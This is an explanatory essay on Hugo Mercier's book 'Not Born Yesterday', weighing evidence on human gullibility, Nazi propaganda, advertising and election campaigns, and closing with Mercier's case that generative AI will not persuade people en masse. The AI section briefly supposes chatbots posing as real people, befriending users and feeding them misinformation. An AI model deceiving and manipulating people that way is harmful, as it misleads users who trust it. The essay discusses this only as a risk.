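# Hugo Mercier's "Not Born Yesterday" and the case against human gullibility

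## How people judge what they are told, according to Mercier

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, studies reasoning and how people evaluate what others tell them. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), a book for general readers, he argues that people are far less gullible than scholars have long supposed. Gullibility here means accepting what others say regardless of whether the message or its source deserves belief. He says people judge messages and speakers rather well, and their usual mistake is to reject something they should have accepted. He also argues that attempts to persuade a whole population at once seldom change many minds.

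The view Mercier opposes, that people are gullible, is very old. Thucydides blamed Athenian blunders in the war against Sparta on demagogues such as Cleon, and Plato turned the complaint into a case against democracy. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier describes this as mostly a right-wing argument for keeping the vote from ordinary people. The left later produced its own version, in which workers fail to rise up because they have absorbed the ideology of the ruling classes. Claims about brainwashing and subliminal advertising followed in mid-twentieth-century America, and Mercier calls both myths.

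Social psychologists seemed to confirm in the laboratory that people are gullible. Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several confederates had given the same wrong answer. Mercier reports that participants erred more than 30 per cent of the time, and that more than 60 per cent of them followed the group at least once. People facing a unanimous group therefore mostly trusted their own eyes, although textbooks present the result as blind conformity.

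Mercier's alternative goes back to a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and five others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Mercier reviewed the evidence from psychology and social science in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). By the time he wrote *Not Born Yesterday*, he had renamed the mechanisms "open vigilance", for reasons based on the evolutionary argument.

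### Why evolution should not have produced gullible people

Mercier takes the argument from work on animal signals by Richard Dawkins and a colleague in the 1970s and 1980s. If sending signals brought senders no benefit on average, natural selection would remove the habit. It would also remove the habit of listening if listening did receivers more harm than good, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. So wherever communication has lasted, both senders and receivers must gain from it on average, and something must keep the signals honest enough to be worth attending to.

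Honest communication is possible even between enemies. Some gazelles leap up and down on the spot when wild dogs hunt them. A lame, old or sick gazelle cannot do this, so the leap is good evidence that the animal would outrun the pack, and the dogs benefit from heeding it. Communication can also fail between a mother and her foetus. The foetus gains from taking more resources than is best for its mother to give, and a foetus that exaggerated its needs could copy any honest signal. Both produce large amounts of hormones, and the foetus ends up with about what it would have got anyway.

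Human speech has no equivalent of the leap, since a false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one. Listeners therefore have to guard against being misled. Sperber and colleagues point out that people rely on talk for almost everything, even though other people's interests rarely match their own exactly. They infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from listening.

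Mercier thinks human evolution started from a refusal to listen, rather than from a credulity that listeners slowly unlearned as liars improved. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they live among rivals and have little reason to take hints. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was more like the chimpanzee, humans began by rejecting almost everything they were told and became more open as better checking made it safe enough to do so. This growing openness is why Mercier's term for how people judge what they are told is "open vigilance".

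The argument shows only that listening benefits people on average, so it is compatible with a good deal of successful lying. It also concerns the conditions in which the mind evolved, and Rob Wiblin pressed Mercier on this point in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Human taste was a sound guide to diet until food scientists invented products such as flavoured crisps. Similarly, people now hear claims from strangers they will never meet, some of whom have studied persuasion professionally.

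Mercier accepts the mismatch but plays down the damage. Even overweight people, he says, miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent. This is weak reassurance, since a small surplus kept up for years is how people become overweight. His stronger reply is that people who distrust vaccines or think an election was fraudulent have heard the accurate account and rejected it. If he is right, rejecting accurate information causes more trouble in the modern environment than believing false information.

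### Plausibility, argument and trust

Listeners first check whether a message is plausible. To understand a sentence at all, they have to relate it to what they already believe, so someone who hears that there is an elephant in his garden notices at once that this fits badly with what he knows. By default, people reject messages that clash with their beliefs. Someone who starts out wrong may therefore stay wrong, though he should not become more wrong. In one famous experiment, supporters of the Iraq War did grow more supportive after learning that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Mercier knows of two documented "backfire" effects of this kind, compared with dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments in which people moved in the direction of the evidence, though not always far enough.

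A good argument can persuade people of something that clashes with what they already believe. Experimenters give people short logical or mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Most people choose that answer and feel sure about it, but they change their minds quite easily when someone demonstrates the right one. Mercier answers the objection that nobody cares about a puzzle with the example of Kurt Gödel, who proved that the logical foundation Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert wanted for mathematics was impossible. Mercier says they gave up as soon as they read the proof, though Hilbert in fact held out for longer. Proof is the most favorable case for argument, because anyone with the training can check every step. Most arguments about politics or medicine rest on facts that the listener has to take from someone else, so whether they persuade depends a good deal on who that source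 is.

Mercier divides cues about whether to trust a speaker into competence and incentives. People keep track of who is in a position to know. A friend who saw a mutual acquaintance last week is a better source on her than one who has not seen her for a year, and someone who fixed a computer once gets asked again. Incentives can be short-term. A poker player gains when an opponent folds, so nobody believes even a brother who advises it. Relatives and close friends also have a long-term incentive not to mislead each other, because doing so would damage a valuable relationship. Even young children use some of these cues. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who were kind and who had been right before, and four-year-olds could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false.

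Mercier thinks people err towards trusting too little, because the harm from trusting too little is harder to see than the harm from trusting too much. A man who refuses to lend his neighbour a drill still has his drill, but he never sees the favours he would have had in return. He also learns less about whom to trust. This may explain why the most trusting participants in experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi were also the best at telling who deserved trust, a finding Harkness (2020) picks out in her review of the book.

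Passengers who see an advertisement on a train can make little use of these mechanisms. They do not know how competent the advertiser is, they suspect its motives and they have no time for an argument. They have to judge the message more or less by its plausibility alone, which is why Mercier expects mass persuasion to fail unless it repeats what the audience already thinks.

### How far people move towards advice

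Psychologists have put numbers on the default. In a typical experiment a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and may then revise. The measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that the Nile is 5,000 miles long and hears that an equally informed person said 3,000. Mercier says that people move about a third of the way toward the other person's guess on average, which would bring this person to roughly 4,333 miles. Averaging the two guesses would give 4,000. Averaging is usually the better policy when two people are equally knowledgeable and guessed independently, because their errors partly cancel.

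*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Mercier co-wrote, put the typical shift lower, at 20 to 30 per cent. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 48 per cent of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested high quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 32 per cent when it suggested low quality. Even a seeming expert gets slightly less than equal weight, as Mercier would expect. The figure for poor advisers fits his account less well, because people were not very discerning and discounted an apparent novice only a little more than an ordinary stranger.

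People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. To test this, Trouche and colleagues asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed each of them another participant's answers and let them revise their own. On one question, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that the participant's own estimate appeared as the other person's advice and an arbitrary number appeared as the participant's estimate. About a quarter said afterwards that they had noticed. The others still leaned towards the number they believed was theirs, even though any reasons they had for their original estimate supported the "advice". Trouche and colleagues attribute this to "vigilant conservatism", an evolved habit of discounting what others say unless there is some cue that they are reliable, because others' interests rarely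 match one's own.

A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots alongside seven computer-generated advisers. Participants relied more on the better advisers but still overweighted their own judgement, even when told how accurate they and the advisers were. This hurt them most when the adviser was good. Yet these advisers had no interests to be wary of. Either the habit operates even when there is no one to guard against, or some of it is overconfidence in one's own view and has little to do with defence.

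### Tired and distracted listeners

People commonly assume that those who are tired or distracted are easier to persuade, and the belief in brainwashing rested on this assumption. It would be right if people accepted messages by default and needed effort to reject them, as Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the early 1990s. They taught participants invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each sentence with a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the sentence as true.

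Sperber and colleagues reply that people can infer nothing from being told that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. In a later experiment, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

In Mercier's theory, people reject by default whatever clashes with their existing beliefs. Accepting it takes effort and attention, because they have to follow an argument or weigh the speaker's credentials. Listeners who don't pay that attention keep the view they had. Consistent with this, Trouche and colleagues found that participants under time pressure were no less attached to their own estimates. The prediction covers only messages that clash with existing beliefs, so a tired person can still accept something false that sounds right.

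### Obedience, lies and confidence tricks

Mercier argues that people weigh sources sensibly, so he has to explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's experimenter asked participants to give electric shocks of rising voltage to a "learner" whenever he made a mistake. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but about 60 per cent of participants are usually said to have continued to the highest voltage. Mercier thinks this figure is inflated, because many participants said afterwards that they had doubts about the setup, and these participants were the most likely to continue to the end. Only about a quarter of those who had no doubts did so. Participants also did not obey bare commands, so the experimenter had to argue that the work mattered for science and that he took responsibility. He did so in a white coat at Yale, and participants had good reason to think that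 Yale would not let anyone come to harm.

The true figure for believers may be higher than a quarter, which is already a lot of people, because a man who has just given what looked like a dangerous shock has an obvious motive for saying he knew it was fake. Mercier grants that many participants were in real distress and that the result remains informative.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, poses a more general challenge with his truth-default theory, which holds that people believe one another unless something triggers suspicion. His *When to believe lies* sums up hundreds of studies in which people tried to tell true statements from lies. They got 54 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. They leaned towards belief even after a warning that some speakers might be lying, and so they recognised truths more often than lies. The philosopher Joseph Shieber, in *An Idle and Most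 False Imposition*, concludes that people are vigilant but that their vigilance does not track honesty or competence. If he is right, vigilance cannot serve the purpose it has in the evolutionary argument.

Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour. Even three-year-olds can lie without giving themselves away. These researchers argue that listeners rely instead on what they already know and on what the speaker stands to gain, and a viewer who sees only a stranger's manner has neither kind of information. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, agrees that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a message gives useful evidence. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that most speech is honest largely because listeners are vigilant. Lying is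 risky among people who compare notes and remember, so most speakers do not try it, and listeners can do well without catching many liars.

This makes the two theories more alike than their slogans suggest. In both, people accept an ordinary statement from someone with no visible reason to lie, so they will usually believe a plausible lie from someone whose motive is hidden. The theories differ more over speakers whose interests conflict with the listener's. On this point, *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* reports that players in a game who had weak evidence rejected honest, helpful suggestions from better-informed players on 13 per cent of trials, and did worse as a result. A simple truth default would not lead us to expect these rejections, although they did not happen most of the time.

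Confidence tricksters rely on such lies, and Mercier once fell for one. A respectable-looking man claimed to be a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet, and Mercier gave him twenty euros for a taxi. Mercier compares him to Samuel Thompson, the original "con man", who operated in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson would greet a stranger like an old acquaintance, lament that people no longer trusted each other and dare the stranger to trust him with a watch. Mercier thinks that some handed one over without really trusting him, because they were afraid that refusing would cause a scene.

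William Buckner, in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, replies that this explanation makes deception look common, because every society has norms of courtesy and deference and people willing to exploit them. He suspects that vigilance has encouraged more elaborate deceptions, such as the increasingly impressive performances of competing shamans. He also doubts that the failures of modern propaganda reveal much about people's evolved talent for deceit, since people did not evolve with mass media. Mercier can answer that handing over a watch out of embarrassment is not the same as believing. That defends his theory of belief, but the deception still succeeded. Buckner accepts that people are not intrinsically gullible. He disagrees with Mercier about how often deception benefits the deceiver, which anecdotes cannot settle.

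### Beliefs that people do not act on

Millions of people nonetheless say they believe absurd things. Mercier explains this by distinguishing intuitive from reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs freely guide what people infer and do. They can come from perception or from simple testimony. If Mercier's wife says she will be at home tonight, for example, he plans his evening around it. People may hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little effect on what they do. Reflective beliefs can also be true, such as Mercier's certainty that the Earth is moving rapidly round the sun, even though he does not feel the motion.

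Conspiracy theories are his main example. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is afraid, so she keeps quiet or contacts a journalist anonymously. People who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to say so openly, with no apparent fear of an agency they describe as all-powerful and murderous. In Pakistan, where people do fear the intelligence services, nobody holds public conferences about those services' crimes.

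Wiblin suggested to Mercier that the argument might be a bait-and-switch, which relabels false beliefs so that they no longer count as gullibility. Mercier partly agreed. He said people check a claim more carefully when being wrong would harm them, and less carefully when it wouldn't. False beliefs of the second kind may even benefit the people who hold them, by winning them status or company among fellow believers, whatever the effect on society.

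The theory would be circular if inaction were the only mark of a reflective belief, because no false belief could then count against it. But action at great personal risk or loss would count against it, and Mercier describes two awkward cases at the start of his book. The Xhosa of South Africa killed thousands of their own cattle and burned their fields after a young prophetess promised that the dead would rise against the British. In 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch carried an assault rifle into a Washington pizzeria to free children he wrongly believed were held there. Mercier thinks credulity is the wrong explanation for such episodes, but the people involved did act on their beliefs.

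Wiblin looked for more false beliefs that many people act on at their own expense and could have checked in a couple of hours. Mercier said that amateur day trading resembles gambling, which people take up without anyone talking them into it. He was less sure about multilevel marketing, where recruits buy stock to sell to their friends and nearly all of them lose money. He suggested that some enjoy the selling, and said that he did not know how bad the losses were. Multilevel marketing is the harder case for him because the pitch often comes from a friend, and according to his theory it is sensible to trust friends.

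### Failures that Mercier admits

People judge whether a claim is plausible by checking it against their existing beliefs, so the check is only as good as those beliefs. Perhaps a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most of them without having heard of the Greek and Roman physicians who wrote theories of it. Mercier infers that people find the idea of letting something bad out of a sick body attractive. By contrast, some people have resisted vaccination wherever doctors introduced it, though their stated reasons have varied from autism to sterility to turning into a cow. Mercier thinks they feel uneasy first and find a reason afterwards. Traditions of Conflict describes this less favourably, as credulity about whatever fits people's preconceptions, which deceivers can exploit. Mercier is still puzzled by homoeopathy, which is especially popular in France. He asked readers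 of the book for an explanation but has not received a good one.

Mercier also admits that people are poor at noticing when opinions share a source. Ten friends who agree look like ten pieces of evidence, even if all ten got the idea from the same person. Traditions can last this way, because a child hears the same thing from parents, uncles and neighbours and cannot see that the previous generation taught them all. Their agreement is still some evidence, since each of them presumably had a reason to trust the source, but it is much weaker evidence than independent judgements would be. Economists have modelled how such agreement could grow, with each newcomer adding weight to an early mistake. In experiments, according to Mercier, this process tends to break down because every group has a few people stubborn enough to ignore everybody else.

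## What propaganda, advertising and political campaigns achieve

If Mercier is right about how people check what they are told, a poster or broadcast should persuade them only if it fits what they already believe. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier says people are "largely immune to mass persuasion" and expects most propaganda, campaigning and advertising to fail.

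When a message succeeds, anyone can defend the prediction by saying that the audience must have been ready for it. Studies that measure the audience's earlier attitudes separately test the prediction better, and two studies of Nazi Germany did this.

### Hitler's speeches and Nazi radio

Mercier thinks demagogues mostly voice opinions their audience already holds. In Harkness's summary of the book, demagogues have succeeded either by taking up popular ideas or by repression. Hitler is the obvious challenge to this view. His party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932. Between March 1927 and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

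Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's speeches won votes by comparing how the vote changed between elections in places within ten kilometres of a speech and in places he did not visit. Because Hitler chose his venues carefully, they matched each visited area with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. The vote changed no more in areas with several speeches than in areas with one.

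The exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932, when Hitler's speeches did win him votes. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, restricted the campaign to six days and stayed out of it, while Hitler flew around the country to 21 rallies. In most elections, rival campaigns respond to each other, and any effects may cancel out or fade before anyone can measure them.

Mercier relies on this study, but it is narrower than his claim about propaganda. A comparison of visited and unvisited places cannot detect an effect that reached the whole country at once, such as Hitler's growing fame. Selb and Munzert doubt that this matters much, because the Nazis had little access to the radio and the German press was fragmented. They also measured only what a visit from Hitler added to the party's other efforts.

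*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses a reversal in the political slant of German radio. From 1929, radio carried political news that favoured the Weimar government, and the Nazis got no airtime. Hitler took control of it when he became chancellor in January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete. The researchers predicted signal strength in each place from the location and power of the transmitters, and compared places with good and bad reception.

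"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933, instead of 43.9. The 1933 difference is about a quarter of the party's gain over the previous four months, when it was also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. Shifts of three or four points are modest, but they are hard to reconcile with Mercier's statement that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience.

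The audience's earlier attitudes mattered in the way Mercier predicts. Adena and colleagues measured a place's past antisemitism by its pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–50, or by its vote for extreme nationalists in 1924. Where antisemitism had a long history, exposure to Nazi radio increased both antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews, which often followed denunciations by neighbours. Where antisemitism had been weak despite a sizeable Jewish community, exposure reduced both. Broadcasts that merely told antisemites they could act without fear of punishment would not have caused this reduction. Some listeners seem to have changed their minds, some of them against the regime.

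### Children who grew up under the Nazis

The evidence on schooling is harder for Mercier to explain. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, analysed surveys of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, conducted in 1996 and 2006, more than 50 years after the Nazi regime fell. They counted as committed antisemites those who scored at least 6 out of 7 on each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4 per cent of all respondents met this standard, but among those born in the 1930s about 10 per cent did, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after.

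Mercier can point out that the increase was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912, and that it was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members per head. Because of the second finding, Voigtländer and Voth think that schools were probably more effective than broadcasts or films. But they still estimate an increase of more than four percentage points in places where the antisemitic parties had won no votes. Some of those places had no antisemitic candidate to vote for, so they may have been less tolerant than the lack of votes suggests. Even so, older prejudice seems to have strengthened the indoctrination without being necessary for it.

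He could also reply that schooling is not mass persuasion in his sense. Children know their teachers, have good reason to trust them, and have few beliefs to check a lesson against. In this case they also heard the same thing in the Hitler Youth, and few adults were willing to contradict it. This all fits his theory of when people accept what they hear. But he would be conceding a great deal, because it means that a government can change what a generation believes if it controls the people children trust.

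### Getting people to comply

Force works much less well on adults' beliefs. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them study Mao. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he thought two prisoners had gone over to China, and that they did so only to end the mistreatment. In fact, twenty-one Americans refused to go home after the armistice, out of more than 4,000 who survived captivity, and most of them later returned. That is still very few, given that people at the time feared these methods as brainwashing. Other prisoners signed confessions or made broadcasts for their captors, but statements made under such treatment are poor evidence of what they believed.

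Mercier also doubts that public praise for dictators reflects sincere belief. He borrows the political scientist Xavier Márquez's idea of "flattery inflation." Everyone around a dictator has a reason to flatter him, so ordinary flattery doesn't prove loyalty, and a courtier who wants to stand out has to say something that makes him look ridiculous to everyone else. This could explain why a North Korean official said the country's leader could teleport, though Mercier is sure the official would have been shocked to see it happen.

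Governments can also keep people from learning things, which may be easier than persuading them. Mercier thinks Russian propaganda about the invasion of Ukraine worked mostly by shutting out foreign media, so that Russians kept the low opinion of Ukraine they already had. He says that in the Second World War Germans stopped believing their government's broadcasts, and the government settled for trying to discredit the BBC. The Chinese authorities flood social networks with celebrity gossip when a scandal threatens to bring people together. He offers these as examples and has not measured their effects. If he is right about them, people who resist propaganda quite well can still be badly misinformed.

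### Election campaigns and partisan television

Research on campaigns began with the same fear of propaganda. Selb and Munzert recount that Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had watched Hitler's apparent success, repeatedly surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential race. He found that the campaign mostly activated leanings voters already had.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which Mercier uses in his book. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters by post, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare them with voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. Contact made long before polling day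 sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label.

Research published since Mercier's book mostly supports his view. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments they had run during the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched one or more of 49 real political advertisements or an unrelated one. The political advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, the latter too little to distinguish from zero. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages, so the low average does not seem to hide a group of highly persuadable people.

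In a study released in 2025, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues recruited more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users and removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to supporters of the candidate's own party.

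All these experiments measure what a little more campaigning adds when voters have already heard plenty from both sides. They don't show what would happen if one side fell silent, as Hindenburg did in 1932. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw examined American elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising shifted far more votes in races for lesser-known offices, such as state treasurer, than in presidential races. This finding is consistent with Mercier's view, since people who know nothing about a candidate have no beliefs for an advertisement to contradict. But it also means that mass persuasion works on many of the choices voters make.

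Partisan television is a stronger counterexample. The conservative channel Fox News reached some American towns before others, depending largely on the local cable company. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. They calculated that it had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu later estimated the channel's effect from its position in the cable line-up, since people watch more of a channel with a low number. Their model implies that, without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure depends heavily on the model, but it suggests that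 years of daily viewing influence voters more than a few advertisements do.

In an experiment published in 2025, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. The viewers learned things that Fox had barely covered, and some of their political attitudes shifted. Most of the change disappeared after the payments stopped and they went back to Fox. The shift is awkward for Mercier because one would expect committed partisans to reject whatever CNN told them, but the fact that it mostly faded is easier to reconcile with his view.

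Mercier could say that viewers choose Fox because they agree with it. That is true, but the comparisons between towns and between channel positions were designed to separate the channel's influence from its viewers' tastes. He could also say that viewers trust Fox's presenters much as they would trust an acquaintance, which resembles the reply about Nazi schools. But if a broadcaster can earn that trust from millions of strangers, mass persuasion does not always lack the cues that his theory says it needs.

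Small effects can also have large consequences. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. An effect of half a percentage point would have been many times that margin. Mercier's claim is about how many minds change, so it can be true even if propaganda or advertising decides who governs.

### Why companies advertise

A famous story about the power of advertising is false. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have sold far more Coca-Cola and popcorn by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had no real data. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that there is no evidence subliminal influence works at all, which slightly overstates the case. In a 2006 laboratory study by Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus, flashing the name of an iced tea made participants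 more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

Ordinary advertising often achieves little too. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis persuaded eBay to stop paying for advertisements that appeared when people searched for the company's own name. Almost all the people who would have clicked on them reached the site anyway through the unpaid link below. The researchers then switched off eBay's other search advertisements in a random selection of regions. New and occasional customers bought less without them, but frequent customers, who accounted for most of the cost, bought as much as before. Overall, the advertisements lost money. This is roughly what one would expect if they brought eBay to the attention of some people who didn't have it in mind and gave the rest no new information.

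In 2021, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman published a broader study of television advertising for 288 consumer goods brands. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by only about 1 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the brands would have made more money by advertising slightly less. Firms may overspend because many customers who see advertisements buy the product, and only an experiment, or something close to one, can show whether they would have bought it anyway.

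An advertisement can nonetheless be profitable without changing any belief that matters to the buyer. In a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict, Mercier observes that different brands of soda, toothpaste or detergent are virtually identical, so it is reasonable to let a small discount or an appealing advertisement settle the choice. Suppose a firm sells £100 million of toothpaste a year and keeps 30 pence of every extra pound of sales as profit, before advertising costs. A £200,000 advertisement that raised sales by 1 per cent would bring in £300,000 of profit, £100,000 more than it cost, and the shoppers who switched would have equally clean teeth with either brand.

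William Buckner, the critic at Traditions of Conflict, replies that a mind that responds to such minor nudges is open to manipulation. How much this matters depends on what the buyer has at stake. Cigarettes are also on Mercier's list, and an advertisement that helps someone start smoking would matter far more than one that only changes which brand a smoker picks.

Mercier thinks sellers mostly compete to satisfy wants that people already have. His clearest example is bloodletting, which arose independently in many cultures. George Washington's doctors took about two and a half litres of his blood for a throat infection in 1799, and he died soon afterwards. Hunter-gatherers bled the sick without any elaborate theory. Mercier suggests that such theories, like the ancient one of bodily humours, came later, in cities where physicians competed for patients who already wanted bleeding and would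 choose the physician with the best explanation. On this view, marketing affects which remedy people buy but has little to do with why they want one. The wide spread of bloodletting is good evidence that nobody had to invent the demand, though it doesn't show how many more people were bled because a respected doctor recommended it.

### What does change minds

Conversation has a better record of persuading people than broadcasting. For their 2016 paper *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla sent 56 canvassers to voters' homes in Miami. The canvassers talked with some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. With other voters, they talked about recycling. Of the 501 participants, those who had discussed transgender people felt about ten points warmer towards them afterwards, on a scale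 from 0 to 100, than those who had discussed recycling. The difference lasted at least three months.

Mercier calls the effect "small but discernible", which understates the result of this experiment but fits later ones. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. Conversations in which both sides told personal stories without judging each other reduced hostility to unauthorised immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments had no effect. This fits poorly with Mercier's theory, which gives good arguments a large role. However, Mercier told 80,000 Hours that canvassers can also share experiences and ask for empathy, and voters have little reason to believe arguments from a stranger at the door.

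Opinions can change much more over decades. Support for gay marriage has grown enormously in Western countries over the past 40 years. Most of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones, but many individuals also changed their minds. Mercier attributes this to the issue staying prominent for years while people heard arguments from relatives, friends and colleagues. These people have the trust and time that advertisers lack, and a campaign can't easily produce such conversations on a large scale.

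He admits that "we don't really know" how much of the change these conversations caused. He cites research in which people who talked about climate change became more likely to accept that humans cause it, and more eager to talk about it again. Conversation may also spread the effects of mass persuasion further than most experiments can measure. Political scientists describe a "two-step flow", in which a few people take an opinion from the media or the government and pass it on to others who trust them. An experiment that tracks only the people who received a leaflet doesn't count anyone they went on to convince.

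## Mercier's argument that AI will not persuade people en masse

Mercier doubts that AI will persuade many people, because it makes persuasive material easier to produce without giving anyone more time to read it or more reason to believe it. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) applied this reasoning to generative AI, systems that quickly produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Mercier returned to the subject in his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, probably in early 2024, where they talked mostly about large language models. These are neural networks that learn to process and write text from enormous quantities of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them.

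Those are Mercier's fullest statements on AI, and both predate the main experiments in which chatbots changed people's minds in conversation. His co-authors, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, have kept writing about AI and persuasion without him, and he may not share their later arguments.

### More, better and more personal misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, even if AI lets anyone produce false stories at almost no cost. A bigger supply would matter only if false stories were scarce, or if many people wanted some they could not find. Misinformation is already plentiful online and, unlike good journalism, is rarely behind a paywall. Yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small, very active group of people consumes most of it, and they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Similarly, conspiracy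 theories are easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

Most of Mercier's case about AI rests on the attention limit, the claim that influence depends on how much people read and watch, regardless of how much content there is. Even someone who wanted more misinformation would have only so many hours to spend on it.

The three researchers also doubt that AI will persuade many more people by making false stories more convincing. They argue that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often do not bother with it, perhaps because a polished fake can look less authentic than a rough one. In 2023 fact-checkers were struggling less with deepfakes than with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. Politicians also do not need AI to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Donald Trump was already questioning the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017.

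A campaign that used AI to tailor false stories to each reader would still have to pay to put them in front of that reader, and AI does not reduce this cost. Research on tailored political advertising has found small effects that vary with context. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that language models hold no direct information about their users. That was a fair objection to models writing advertisements for strangers, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot whose user has spent an hour telling it his problems.

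They also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive news media, and that they cannot rule out more harm elsewhere. They credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in those countries, so their reassurance depends on those people being able to continue their work. In a footnote, they mention chatbots that might pose as real people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation. They call this "entirely speculative" and do not discuss it further.

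### The arithmetic of reliable news

Honest journalists can use AI too, and people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore argue that for AI to shift the balance toward misinformation, the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times as large for misinformation as for reliable news. They take the figure from a 2022 paper that Altay and Mercier wrote with Alberto Acerbi.

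Suppose a woman reads 1,000 news stories a year, of which 50 are false. If AI makes reliable stories 1 per cent more appealing, and she reads more of them in proportion, she will read 9.5 more reliable stories. For her to read 9.5 more false ones as well, their appeal would have to rise by 19 per cent. If only 10 of her 1,000 stories were false to begin with, it would have to rise by 99 per cent. The general rule is:

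required ratio of gains in appeal = reliable stories read ÷ false stories read

The "balance" here is between the extra stories of each kind. The share of false stories rises whenever their appeal grows faster than that of reliable ones. If false stories became 10 per cent more appealing and reliable ones 1 per cent, the woman in the first example would read 55 false stories instead of 50, and their share would rise from 5 to 5.4 per cent. The argument works only if her extra reliable stories make up for the five extra false ones, which is doubtful if one of the five puts her off a vaccine.

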